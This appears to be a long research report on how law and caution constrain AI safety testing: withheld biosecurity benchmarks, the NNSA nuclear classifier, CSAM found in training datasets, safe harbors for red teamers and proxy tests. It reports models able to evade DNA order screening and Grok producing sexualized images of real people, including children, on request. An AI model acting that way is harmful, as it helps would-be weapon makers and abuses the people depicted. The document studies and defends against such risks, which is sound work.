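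Ackerman and colleagues share their list of 117 tasks only with vetted users, because the order of the tasks could serve as a blueprint for an attack. The public version of their framework omits the details of four of the nine categories, but people with a record of AI safety work can request them. The team also did not name the model, because it rarely refuses such prompts and naming it could help an attacker find it.

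An information hazard review led to the decision to hide the four categories. The team also withheld the tasks and the model's name because of concerns about misuse, not because of a legal prohibition. Outsiders can therefore examine the method and the arithmetic, but they cannot repeat the trial without the restricted prompts and the model's name.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) measures whether a model can solve problems that arise in virology laboratories. Dozens of virologists with doctorates contributed to its 322 questions, which combine text and images and draw on practical knowledge that scientists often learn from colleagues instead of papers.

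Virologists who took the test with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own areas of expertise. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8 percent and did better than 94 percent of the experts on questions in each expert's own area. Developers were still using the test more than a year later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 included it in the evaluation of chemical and biological risk, with a contribution from the Center for AI Safety.

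Anthropic has also found models outperforming experts on several tests, especially in molecular biology. But experts answering a written question cannot examine the equipment or repeat the experiment, as they would at work. The test measures whether a model gives good advice, not whether a beginner could carry it out.

The test's makers do not publish the questions or answers. This makes it harder for an attacker to use the answers and keeps them out of training data, so a high score is less likely to reflect memorization. No general US law required the makers to withhold this material, and keeping the answers unpublished can bring them under export control.

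The holder of a private set can reduce this problem by running the test itself and giving the developer only a score, so the developer's staff never receive the answers. The public has to trust both the holder's questions and the reported result. If the holder instead gives the developer the full set, the developer can investigate individual errors, but more people have access to the answers, which can then more easily leak into training data.

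### Tests in which the model uses biological software

Models can now use software and databases to complete tasks for a user, so newer test sets include such tasks as well as questions. *ABC-Bench* (2026) recommends tasks that would matter to an attacker but carry little information hazard. It also recommends that the tasks follow the steps of a path to harm, so evaluators can estimate whether a model could complete the whole path.

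SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that models can write code for a laboratory robot, evade the screening of DNA orders and design DNA fragments that fit together. Designing DNA and programming robots have many ordinary uses, so general versions of these tasks are easier to share lawfully than instructions for a listed pathogen. Choosing dual-use tasks is still a precaution, since American criminal law does not forbid an honest team to write more dangerous ones.

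RAND has tested whether models can choose the right specialized biology software for a job. One of its two question sets is "decontextualized", meaning the questions have no surrounding scenario. Such questions disclose less about weapons and give a model fewer reasons to refuse, but they also reveal less about how the model would respond to a user who openly described a harmful goal.

*DRYLAB-Bench* (October 2026) took nearly the opposite approach, with design tasks that it calls "genuinely hazardous". Two computational biologists led the scenario design, working from a list of risks based on sources such as the Biological Weapons Convention and World Health Organization guidance. The paper argues that tests of recall miss the extra risk from models that can use biological design tools. To limit the danger, it relies on a safe way of validating the designs.

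This gives more direct evidence than questions about related knowledge. But the outputs may be unsafe to share even if they can be validated safely. A new design for a listed pathogen could be controlled technology, and the team would then have to protect its results even if it could publish every prompt.

### Measuring whether people do better with a model's help

Anthropic argues that written tests are not enough and that evaluators also need studies with real people, in conditions close to the threat they are worried about. Researchers cannot let volunteers make weapons, so they measure a stand-in, such as a written plan or a harmless laboratory task.

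*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) used written plans. Participants worked through one scenario for each type of CBRN weapon (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) within a fixed budget, and recorded on a structured form what they would do at each phase. The first day's session lasted six hours. The organizers gave participants a sample plan to show how much detail to include, and checked the plans before sending them to experts for grading.

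Nobody in such a study handles a pathogen or a toxic chemical, so laboratory rules do not apply. But in Britain, a team would need a reasonable excuse under section 58 of the Terrorism Act for every copy of the plans it kept. Participants were not asked for a nuclear weapon design in any of the four scenarios, so they were less likely to write down Restricted Data.

A person with a convincing plan may still lack the skill to carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomized trial of practical skill that the research organization Active Site ran from June to August 2025. The trial assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or only the internet. It then gave them laboratory tasks that together resembled a process for producing a virus from genetic material, as a substitute for work with a dangerous virus.

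Only four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without (6.6 percent) finished the core tasks, so the study could not detect a modest difference in the completion rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, though this difference could have been chance. A combined analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

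These results are a reason for caution about the virology scores. In the same year that a model beat most virologists on a written test, access to models did not clearly help novices finish the practical work. The trial does not show that current models give little help, because the models of 2026 are much stronger than the ones it tested. Laboratory studies take months to run and analyze, so developers have usually released newer models by the time the results appear.

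Harmless materials are the better choice for both legal and safety reasons. In the United States, the select-agent rules would bar most ordinary volunteers from handling select agents. Some other dangerous organisms are legal to obtain, but a responsible team would still avoid exposing beginners to them. Most advice on basic laboratory technique is also too general to fall under export controls, so this kind of study causes fewer problems with foreign volunteers.

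### A nuclear classifier built across the secrecy boundary

Private teams have fewer options for building nuclear test sets because the government controls much of the information needed to judge a model's answers. In October 2024, President Biden signed a memorandum calling on the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI safety in classified settings, according to Axios. The NNSA, the agency that maintains the US nuclear stockpile, had already begun red teaming Anthropic's models. After about a year of that work, the two organizations started building a classifier to recognize worrying conversations about nuclear weapons.

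The NNSA had to keep some of its knowledge classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so neither could simply hand over its data. The NNSA solved part of this problem with a shareable list of warning signs that distinguish possible weapons work from discussions of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier, and used example prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial test prompts, some harmful and some harmless.

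FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that Anthropic used more than 300 artificial prompts, rather than real conversations, to protect privacy. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether each score matched the expected label. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

This arrangement fits easily within the secrecy rules because an NNSA specialist who labels a prompt "harmful" reveals much less than one who marks which of ten weapon descriptions is correct. Anthropic gets a working filter without learning the classified reasons for the warning signs. But it cannot independently check whether the list omits something important, and it would not know if a label were wrong for a classified reason.

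In the preliminary test, the classifier detected 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. Because every error was a missed harmful prompt, the 3.8 percent of prompts it mislabeled were 5.2 percent of the harmful ones. About 73 percent of the prompts were therefore harmful, which leaves only about 80 harmless ones in a set of 300.

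Finding no false alarms among 80 harmless prompts is encouraging but not conclusive, because a classifier that wrongly flags 3.7 percent of harmless prompts would still have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of them. Real users rarely ask about building nuclear weapons, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce many more false alarms than genuine detections. At a rate of 1 percent, a million harmless conversations would produce 10,000 false alarms.

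The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic applied it to a share of real conversations. During a period of news about the Middle East, it flagged some discussions of current events that mentioned nuclear weapons. Anthropic corrected these errors by having another system summarize several flagged conversations together, which supplied the missing context. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic has not published a detection rate for real conversations, which would be hard to calculate without knowing how many harmful conversations the classifier missed.

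The published error rates are for this filter and do not show how much Claude knows about weapon design. The NNSA's red teaming examined that knowledge in a secure environment, and the public cannot see the questions or grade the answers. Anthropic has offered to share its approach with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but another developer would still need the NNSA's help to test for secret information.

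Such a partnership also depends on political relations. In February 2026, President Trump directed federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with Anthropic's technology, and by early March the defense secretary had designated the company a "supply chain risk". Salem (2026) noted in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the dispute could affect the nuclear work. A company that loses access to government testers can keep running its classifier, but it cannot lawfully replace the testers' classified knowledge by hiring private experts.

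### How the designs compare

The table compares the main designs. Several teams combine them, for example by testing a model on WMDP first, then using a private set or volunteers to examine it more closely.

| Design | What it measures | Who can check it | Legal problem it avoids | Did law or caution drive the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public proxy (WMDP) | Knowledge near the hazard | Anyone with access to a model | Sharing controlled information, because experts and lawyers screened the questions | Both: caution for the expert screening, export law for the legal review |
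| Private set with answers (Virology Capabilities Test) | Ability to solve practical virology problems | The holder and those it admits | None by itself; keeping answers unpublished can bring export control into play | Caution |
| Restricted prompts without an answer key (B3) | How accurate, complete and dangerous a model's full answers are | Vetted users with expert graders | Storing and sharing controlled reference answers, though outputs may still be controlled | Caution |
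| Government-held test (NNSA red teaming) | Whether a model reveals sensitive nuclear information | Government specialists with clearance | Unauthorized disclosure of Restricted Data | Law |
| Laboratory stand-in (Active Site's trial) | Whether novices complete practical work more often with a model's help | Other laboratories that can repeat the harmless tasks | Registration and approval for work with select agents | Both: law for select agents, caution for other dangerous organisms |

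## Storing test sets and outputs and sharing them

Many teams build their test sets partly from downloaded collections that someone else assembled, which makes them responsible for files that none of them has looked at. Child-safety researchers have found CSAM in one image collection that AI developers used for years, and links to CSAM in another.

### Abuse images behind the links in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of more than five billion links to pictures on the public web. LAION, a German nonprofit, published it for AI research, and developers trained Stable Diffusion on parts of it. Each entry gives a picture's address, its caption and an estimate of how likely it is to be pornographic. Anyone who wants the pictures has to download them from the original sites.

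In the United States, opening suspicious links to check them can itself be a crime. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, relied instead on fingerprints and outside organizations, a method he describes in Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, started with the entries that LAION's own filter had rated most likely to be pornographic. He sent their addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches a picture and compares its fingerprint with those of known abuse images. He passed the addresses of any matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity whose analysts may lawfully look at such material, and they removed the false matches.

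Thiel then searched for entries similar to the confirmed ones. He could do this without viewing the pictures because LAION had a numerical description of each. The search produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates to check with PhotoDNA. A classifier from Thorn screened for uncatalogued abuse images, and the Canadian analysts checked its top results. NCMEC also supplied exact fingerprints of known images, which Thiel compared with those in the list. The researchers viewed no abuse content, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

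The study found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside organizations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). About 30 percent of the links Thiel checked were already dead, so nobody could examine those pictures. He had a "gut feeling" that the true number could be two to five times what he had found.

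LAION disputes such estimates. It compared the list with about 16 million fingerprints from the Canadian Centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, plus those from Thiel, and removed 2,236 links. LAION (2024) called this number an upper limit on links to material those organizations knew about, and said the result refuted claims of many thousands. The result does not refute those claims, because exact fingerprint matching misses a known picture if someone has resized it and can't find one that nobody has catalogued. Only 1,714 of the 3,114 fingerprints that Thiel supplied matched anything in LAION's records, which suggests that exact matching missed some of the entries he had found.

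Someone who held only LAION's list of links had no pictures, and 404 Media reported that the legal status of links to CSAM was unclear. Thiel said that anyone who had downloaded everything did have CSAM, unless they had taken extraordinary measures. He told Hendrix that possession laws were meant for something more intentional than having a thousand unseen files among billions, and that nobody was sure how they applied. A laboratory that kept its old copy after learning of his findings would be in a weaker position, since it could no longer say it had no reason for suspicion. In *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM*, Gupta (2024) urged every organization working on generative AI to search its servers for affected collections and for models trained on them.

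If LAION had published a corrected list with only the illegal links missing, anyone could have compared it with an old copy and obtained a list of links to CSAM. LAION therefore removed about 65 million entries from the research version it released in August 2024, so the 2,236 links make up about one in 29,000 of the deletions. People with old copies can delete everything missing from the new list without learning which entries were illegal.

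### NudeNet and a suspended Google account

NudeNet is a collection of more than 700,000 pictures that researchers use to build software that detects nudity. Unlike LAION-5B, it contains the pictures themselves. Starting in June 2019, anyone could download it from Academic Torrents. In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported nearly 680 images that the Centre knew or suspected were CSAM or other abusive material involving minors. More than 120 showed victims whom the Centre could identify or already knew of.

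That is about one picture in 1,000, and the Centre searched only for CSAM it had seen before. It found more than 250 academic works that cited or used NudeNet, or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 works it examined, 13 had used the pictures and 29 had used the classifier.

The investigation began with a tip from Mark Russo, an independent app developer. According to 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*, he had unzipped NudeNet into his Google Drive to test an on-device nudity detector. Google's automated scanning found CSAM, and on July 31, 2025, he lost access to his email of 14 years and to the services he used to run and monetize his apps. He explained where the files had come from, but Google rejected two appeals. He got his account back months later, when 404 Media asked Google about the case, and the company said its review should have recognized the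 upload as non-malicious. Academic Torrents removed the collection after the Centre contacted it.

Nobody prosecuted Russo, but he lost his tools because he kept test data in the same account as his business. A separate account would have limited the damage. Encrypting the files before uploading them might have kept Google from noticing, but it would not have made it lawful to hold them. It is better to have a collection checked against known fingerprints before storing it.

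Large companies can do this, but they can also do it badly. Amazon scanned its AI training data for known CSAM and sent NCMEC about 380,000 reports in the first half of 2025. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that journalists and lawmakers thought the reports were about AI-generated images because Amazon had ticked a box marked "Generative AI". Amazon says none of the images were AI-generated. It had also set its matching threshold so low that a high percentage of the reports were false alarms. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports included neither the file nor its fingerprint, so investigators had almost nothing to work with. A useful report includes where the file came from, how the software matched it and whether anyone has looked at it.

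### When a test produces an illegal image by accident

Suppose an American team runs 500 harmless prompts about family holidays through an image generator, and an engineer later finds what looks like CSAM in the saved outputs. The team should already have decided what to do in this situation, as the Tech Coalition advises.

Stopping the run should not require a manager's approval. Better still, the team can generate images in small batches and have software check each batch and stop the run at the first warning. The US defense for accidental possession covers fewer than three images, so the team loses it if the overnight run produces four before anyone arrives at work.

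Very few people should look at the image. If the engineer shows it to anyone outside law enforcement, even to ask a colleague whether the person in it seems under 18, that also forfeits the defense. One named person, usually a lawyer, should take a verbal description and decide what happens next. Companies that moderate users' content already have trained reviewers, who are a better choice than engineers if someone does have to look. Kale and colleagues warn that exposure to CSAM can cause trauma and post-traumatic stress disorder.

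Some American academics have legal authority to view illegal material. Two forensic researchers at Purdue University told 404 Media that local law enforcement had deputized them. They work in a secure police facility with cameras and its own network. Few AI teams could arrange anything similar, so most need a contact at a hotline or police force before they start.

**What to report** depends on who ran the test. The duty to report to NCMEC covers companies with online services but probably not a university laboratory using its own computer. For companies' public transparency reports, the Tech Coalition has added guidance that separates images found in red teaming from those that users encountered.

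The duties conflict most over whether to keep or destroy the image. The company must preserve what it reported for a year, but a laboratory that relies on the defense must destroy the image or go to the police, and may not keep a copy. Both need to know in advance where their software makes copies. The company should move the preserved copy to a locked location that the engineers can't open and delete all other copies.

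European law can instead require deletion. After a discussion with Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION said that CSAM data must be deleted immediately. A company that stores the same output in Hamburg and Virginia could therefore have to delete the Hamburg copy and preserve the Virginia one. Keeping image tests on servers in one country avoids this conflict.

The engineers still have to fix the model, and would normally start by reproducing the fault. A record of the exact prompt, settings and random starting noise could let anyone with the model recreate the image, so that record needs the same protection as the image. The engineers can instead work from a general description, such as "a holiday prompt produced sexual content involving a child", and try to fix the fault using lawful proxies, but they may never be able to confirm that the original prompt is now safe.

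Someone who finds CSAM in another organization's collection must also decide whom to tell first. LAION complained that it learned of Thiel's findings from the press one day before publication, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. It argued that security researchers normally warn an organization first so that it can act. An earlier warning would have let LAION take its list down sooner. But the finder has good reason to tell a hotline before the owner, because a hotline can verify the files and get the pictures removed from the sites that host them.

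### Who can open the weapons files

Most weapons material is lawful to hold, so a team storing it mainly needs to control who opens it. The team should sort its files before storing them. If one controlled answer is in a folder with 1,000 harmless questions, a cautious team would keep foreign colleagues out of the whole folder. If the team stores answers separately, a Brazilian engineer in Boston can write the grading software and analyze the scores without opening any answer whose release to that engineer would count as a deemed export.

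To comply with **nationality limits**, the team needs each person's residency and citizenship history, not just a list of passports, and a log of who opened each file. Its contractors have to keep the same records. A contract can forbid a grading company from using subcontractors or foreign staff, but it can't replace an export license. A confidentiality clause only governs what people do after they have seen the answer.

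A separate computer system keeps controlled files away from ordinary email, shared drives and automatic backups. This is simple for storage, but the testers must also send their questions to a model. If the developer hosts the model, the questions and answers pass through the developer's servers and may remain in logs that its foreign employees could read. The testers can ask the developer to switch off logging or restrict access to the logs. Otherwise they need a copy of the model on their own system. The NNSA's top secret environment for testing Claude served a similar purpose.

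A team that stores files in the cloud needs to know which country holds them, who administers the servers, and whether the provider has the encryption keys. Amazon and Microsoft sell separate American cloud services for government work and restrict which staff can administer them. These restrictions reduce the risk that a foreign administrator will see a file, but the team still has to control which colleagues can open it.

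Files also need a deletion date, especially in Britain, where a tester's reasonable excuse for keeping them can lapse once the work is over. But nobody else can check the grading after the team deletes the outputs. The team can reduce this problem by having an outsider check the grading before the deletion date and recording who did it.

**Government institutes** are often best placed to hold the most sensitive test sets. They can employ people with clearance, and they can test several companies' models on the same hidden questions without showing the questions to any of the companies. The classified cyber benchmark that President Trump ordered will presumably work this way. This arrangement has the same drawbacks as any private test set whose holder reports only scores.

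### From scores to full publication

A team doesn't have to choose between secrecy and publishing everything. The table compares four levels of release.

| Level | Example | What outsiders can check | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | Anthropic's results on the Virology Capabilities Test | Whether scores rise or fall from one model to the next | The questions, the answers and the grading |
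| Part of the material | The framework for the bacterial benchmark B3, with details of five of its nine categories | The method and the visible parts | That the hidden parts are of similar quality |
| Gated access | B3's list of tasks, for vetted users | Approved users can examine the material | That the holder admits critics as well as friends |
| Full publication | The WMDP benchmark | Anyone can check each question and rerun the test | That models did not learn the answers in training |

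Detailed results are valuable even when the questions stay secret. Readers can spot the inconsistency in B3's trial results only because the team published more than a single grade.

Sample questions help most if an outsider chooses them at random. Suppose an auditor reads 30 questions from a private set and finds no mistakes. If one question in ten were wrong, this would happen only about 4 percent of the time, so the auditor can be fairly sure that the error rate is lower than that. If one in 20 were wrong, it would happen about 21 percent of the time, so the auditor can't rule that rate out. These figures don't apply to a sample that the team picks itself, because the team could leave out the weak questions.

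"Gated access" covers different arrangements. To get the cleaned LAION list, researchers state their affiliation and consent to using data that may include explicit content. This form discourages casual misuse but would not stop someone willing to lie. B3's holders vet applicants. This is safer but slower, and it gives the holders more control over who can criticize the work. Gated material also doesn't count as published under American export rules, so a biology team that admits ten vetted scientists may need export licenses to share it with some of them.

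Full publication allows the most checking, but nobody can reverse it. Thiel told Hendrix that he could study LAION-5B only because its makers had been open about their data. He suspected that other companies' models had similar problems, but outsiders could not examine their data. Openness also meant that LAION could not recall copies of its dataset, and NudeNet circulated for six years before anyone removed it. A single correct answer in a weapons test set might help an attacker, so the better compromise is usually to publish the scores and method and let an independent auditor see the rest.

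### Company terms that forbid testing

An outside tester who has broken no law can still lose access to the model. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of seven AI companies. The terms for popular systems prohibited jailbreaks and other ways around safeguards, and did not make clear when good-faith research was acceptable. A company could take legal action against a researcher or close their account without explanation.

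The team knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. In one case, an artist who investigated whether Midjourney copied existing images was suspended repeatedly and quickly lost hundreds of dollars in unrefunded subscriptions. Most of the evidence comes from the team's own experience and informal conversations, so it does not show how common suspensions were. The team also describes researchers choosing milder subjects, or testing text instead of images, to avoid trouble.

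Some companies already protected people who reported security flaws, but mainly for traditional problems such as unauthorized access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide alone whether someone had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two broader promises:

- Under a **legal safe harbor**, a company would not sue researchers who followed its rules for disclosing flaws. It would waive the relevant terms of service and treat the research as authorized under the federal hacking law. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, protect users' privacy and usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days.
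- Under a **technical safe harbor**, it would try not to suspend their accounts and would offer a transparent appeal if it did. Universities or other trusted bodies could decide who qualified, so that a company could not admit only friendly researchers.

The second promise matters more for everyday work, because a suspended researcher can't continue even if the company never sues. It is also harder to keep, because an honest tester's prompts look like an attacker's. Longpre and colleagues suggest giving trusted institutions their own access keys and holding them responsible for misuse. Researchers who use open-weight models avoid account suspensions, which is one reason so much independent testing used Meta's Llama models.

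OpenAI extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal, though Longpre and colleagues found its scope ambiguous. Companies have since paid selected outsiders to attack their safeguards. Anthropic began inviting researchers to look for broad jailbreaks in August 2024, and in July 2025 OpenAI opened a program on biological risks to vetted applicants, who had to sign a confidentiality agreement to participate. These programs produce useful tests, but the company still chooses the testers and controls what they can publish, which the 2024 proposal was meant to change.

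A company can't promise that the government won't prosecute a tester. The company's permission can help the tester answer a hacking charge, and its support can help in a weapons case. Under one of the promises that Longpre and colleagues drafted, if someone else takes legal action against a researcher, the company will make known that the researcher acted in good faith. That statement would be evidence of an honest purpose. But a company can't license an export to a foreign tester, and its consent is no defense to a charge of producing CSAM.

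An agreement with a prosecutor offers more protection. 404 Media reported that the Internet Watch Foundation downloads, views and holds CSAM under a memorandum of understanding with the Crown Prosecution Service, the main prosecuting authority in England and Wales. That agreement covers the Foundation's duties, so a tester at an AI company can't rely on it.

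## What testing misses because of these limits

Legal limits and testers' own caution leave four kinds of gap. Some capabilities go untested. Testers measure others only through a proxy that no one has checked against the capability itself. Outsiders cannot verify the results of some tests that companies run. Some systems and testers are left out. The law contributes to each gap, but companies also skip lawful tests because they cost money, distress staff or might produce bad news.

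### Capabilities nobody tests

The most serious untested question is whether a general image generator will produce CSAM when asked. In 2025, Stanford researchers reported that legal risk was hindering red teaming for CSAM at mainstream AI companies (Stanford Cyber Policy Center, *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*). Riana Pfefferkorn, one of the researchers, said in an interview with Hendrix (2026, *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'*) that employees did not want to go to prison for doing their jobs, and that their companies worried about bad publicity as well as prosecution.

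This is good evidence that fear of the law deters testing, but it does not show how many companies do no testing. Stanford HAI's *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* draws on 52 interviews conducted between mid-2024 and early 2025, many of them with people outside the AI industry, such as victims and NCMEC staff. The team could not get interviews with red teaming vendors, who see how several companies test. Practice may have changed since the interviews.

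Some of the missing tests may be lawful. Thorn's reluctance, which Mithani reported, comes partly from uncertainty about which tests are risky. If officials clearly stated what is already allowed, that could lead to more testing without changing the law.

The ban on generating CSAM also prevents full tests of tools meant to protect children. One such tool, image immunization, makes tiny changes to a photograph so that editing software fails to alter it properly. Parents might use it on family pictures before posting them. Kale and colleagues point out that a full test would mean trying to "nudify" a protected photograph of a child. Researchers can test the tool on other kinds of edit, and some have found that enlarging a picture can defeat the protection.

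Researchers who want to know whether a model has memorized CSAM from its training data face the same obstacle, because current methods extract training images by prompting for them. Research on AI agents, which can write and run software for a user, has a related problem. Leading developers lawfully create examples of malicious software to train their safeguards, but Kale and colleagues say that doing the same for "nudifying" software raises harder legal and ethical questions. They have not seen signs that offenders use agents to exploit children, which makes it harder to persuade companies to prepare.

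For weapons, the law leaves fewer capabilities completely untested. The main exception is nuclear weapon design, which private testers cannot properly assess without a government partner.

### What 300 clean proxy trials show

Researchers who cannot use CSAM test their methods on adult nudity or ordinary pictures of children. Mai and colleagues ask whether good results on these substitutes are reliable evidence about the real threat, a problem known as **proxy transfer**. They say results might not transfer because a model may represent the illegal material differently from the substitute, and because offenders may modify models in ways the proxy experiment does not imitate. Researchers could then overstate how well a safeguard works or miss an important way it fails.

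Suppose a team asks an image model 300 times for a harmless combination of concepts it should be unable to draw, and the model never draws it. If p is the model's true failure rate, meaning the chance that it draws the combination on any one request, the chance of 300 clean results in a row is (1 − p)^300. That chance is 5 percent when p is about 1 percent, so the team can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent.

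Even a failure rate of 1 percent would produce about 10,000 failures in a million requests, and a user who tried 300 times would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the team would need about three million trials without a failure.

Even these figures apply only to the harmless combination, and only if real users' requests resemble the team's. They put no limit on the failure rate for CSAM, because none of the 300 trials asked for it. To estimate that rate from the harmless one, the team would need separate evidence of how the two are related. If it knew that a model never produces CSAM more than twice as often as the harmless combination, it could conclude that the CSAM rate is at most about 2 percent. Mai and colleagues treat the question of when such inferences are valid as an open problem.

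The proxy can mislead in either direction. A model may have seen real abuse images in its training data but few examples of the harmless combination, so the proxy would make it look safer than it is. Or a developer may have trained the model to refuse sexual requests involving children but not requests for blond people in glasses, so a high failure rate on the proxy would exaggerate the danger.

The best way to check a proxy is for an authorized laboratory to run both the proxy test and the real test on the same models and publish how closely the results agree. Mai and colleagues suggest that authorized organizations could repeat proxy experiments on real material once the UK's technology testing defence is working. One method, which recognizes CSAM add-ons from their activations, has already worked on adult pornography first and then on real CSAM add-ons. This result supports using pornography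 as a proxy when testing that method, but not when testing what a general image generator will draw.

### Weapons tests without the most sensitive questions

Removing the most sensitive questions from a weapons test can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. The test understates the danger if the model knows the facts that were removed, because no remaining question covers them. It overstates the danger if the model has learned related published facts but cannot manage the difficult steps that the team left out.

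A model's average score may barely change when sensitive questions are left out of a test. Suppose a team writes 1,000 questions, removes the 100 most sensitive and finds that a model answers 90 percent of the rest correctly. Its score on the full set would be between 81 and 91 percent, a range of only 10 points. But an attack might depend on the 100 missing answers, so a model that could answer all of those questions could be much more useful to an attacker than one that could answer none, even though both would get the same public score.

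The check on WMDP's withheld biology questions was reassuring, but it used two models far weaker than today's best, so it would need to be repeated on stronger ones. A private laboratory could lawfully do this for most biology questions, though it might need export licenses for foreign staff.

Once models score near the top of a public test set, small differences between their scores mean little. If a model gets 90 percent of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions right, the margin of error is about 1.6 percentage points either way, so another model that scores 91 percent may be no better.

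The public test set remains useful for testing methods of removing dangerous knowledge, which can change scores substantially, but testers must still check whether someone can restore that knowledge. The set can also show when small open-weight models reach a level that only the largest models used to reach. To compare the strongest models, testers need harder private questions, tasks with many steps, and studies of whether people do better with a model's help.

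### What companies publish about their image generators

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has tested for child safety at all. In a study published in July 2026, Kale and colleagues searched the public documentation of 14 popular image and video generators for a model card or system card, in which a developer describes a model and its tests. They checked whether each card reported evaluations concerning children, explicit sexual content or CSAM.

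| What the public documentation reports | Generators |
|---|---|
| Evaluations concerning children, explicit content and CSAM | Sora, Sora 2 |
| An evaluation of explicit content only | DALL-E 3 |
| A card, but none of these evaluations | Imagen 4, Veo 3.1, FLUX.1, DeepSeek Janus, SDXL, Z-Image |
| No public card | Runway Gen 4.5, Grok Imagine, Midjourney, Pika, Luma |

Nine of the 14 generators had cards, and only two of those cards, both from OpenAI, reported evaluations for CSAM. Kale and colleagues warn that missing documentation does not prove that a safeguard is missing. Runway, for example, had no card for its Gen 4.5 model, but its *Our Approach to Child Safety* describes using hash matching and classifiers to keep sexual content out of its training data, and lists red teaming among its measures.

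Even when a system card mentions CSAM, readers may learn less from it than they expect. OpenAI considers it illegal to red team with even simulated CSAM, so its evaluations of Sora presumably measured something else, such as how well filters block requests. Readers need to know which test a company ran before comparing its result with another company's.

The law only partly explains these gaps in reporting. A company that described generating CSAM in a test could be admitting to a crime. But American companies can generally test legally whether their models make explicit pictures of fictional adults, and only three of the nine cards reported any evaluation of explicit content. Companies could also publish results from tests of their text filters without generating any images.

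Companies have other reasons for saying little. A detailed account of safeguards can help offenders find a weak model, even as it helps careful customers choose a safer one. Companies may also fear that readers will misinterpret failure counts, a risk the Tech Coalition has warned about. The group accepts that legal limits restrict what red teaming can reveal, but says lawful tests still give useful information about vulnerabilities. This is a reasonable defense of proxy tests, and it also supports publishing more about them.

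### Open-weight models, video and the people left out

The gap is widest for open-source models. Kale and colleagues write that most AI-generated abuse material, and most models adapted to make it, come from these models, whose developers cannot see what people do with them after downloading them.

When the law prevents direct testing, researchers must rely on indirect evidence, such as download counts, uploaders' descriptions and sample pictures. Mai and colleagues cite a study that identified 35,000 downloadable model variants that can make nonconsensual sexual images of particular people. But uploaders can move their files to private forums, where researchers lose track of them. A developer can require people to give their contact details and accept rules before downloading a model. This records who downloaded it but cannot control what they do with it.

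Safety researchers have given video less attention than still images, even though its misuse is growing quickly. The Internet Watch Foundation found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 the year before, according to CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025*. Better detection may explain some of the increase, but probably not most of such a large one. In its *AI CSAM Report 2026*, the foundation counted 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, which it said were still a small share of all reports.

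Kale and colleagues say the assessment of video generators for CSAM is largely unexplored. Some lawful work on video safety has begun. SafeGen-Bench, which Mai and colleagues discuss, gives video models pictures and text that are harmless on their own but may produce something harmful together. Three of its ten categories concern celebrities, privacy and sexual content, but it was not designed to test for "nudifying" or CSAM.

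**Small developers and hobbyists** often build on a larger company's model. They may remove its safeguards without realizing it, and may lack the money or knowledge to test the result. Outsiders who study hobbyist communities risk harassment, including having their home addresses published. Publishing a model could also create legal trouble for its maker. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026), a study of German law, considers whether a researcher who publishes a model could be liable for CSAM that other people make with it.

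An exemption from CSAM law would not free foreign and independent researchers from export licensing or from company terms that forbid testing. In February 2025, Stanford HAI found that no major developer comprehensively protected outside evaluators.

### Would lawful tests have caught Grok's failure?

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs. According to Hendrix, Reuters counted 102 attempts in ten minutes to have Grok put people in bikinis, and Grok complied with about one in five. Some of the pictures showed children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, for a figure of 23,000 or more CSAM images. Some of these may have been sexualized pictures outside the US legal definition of CSAM.

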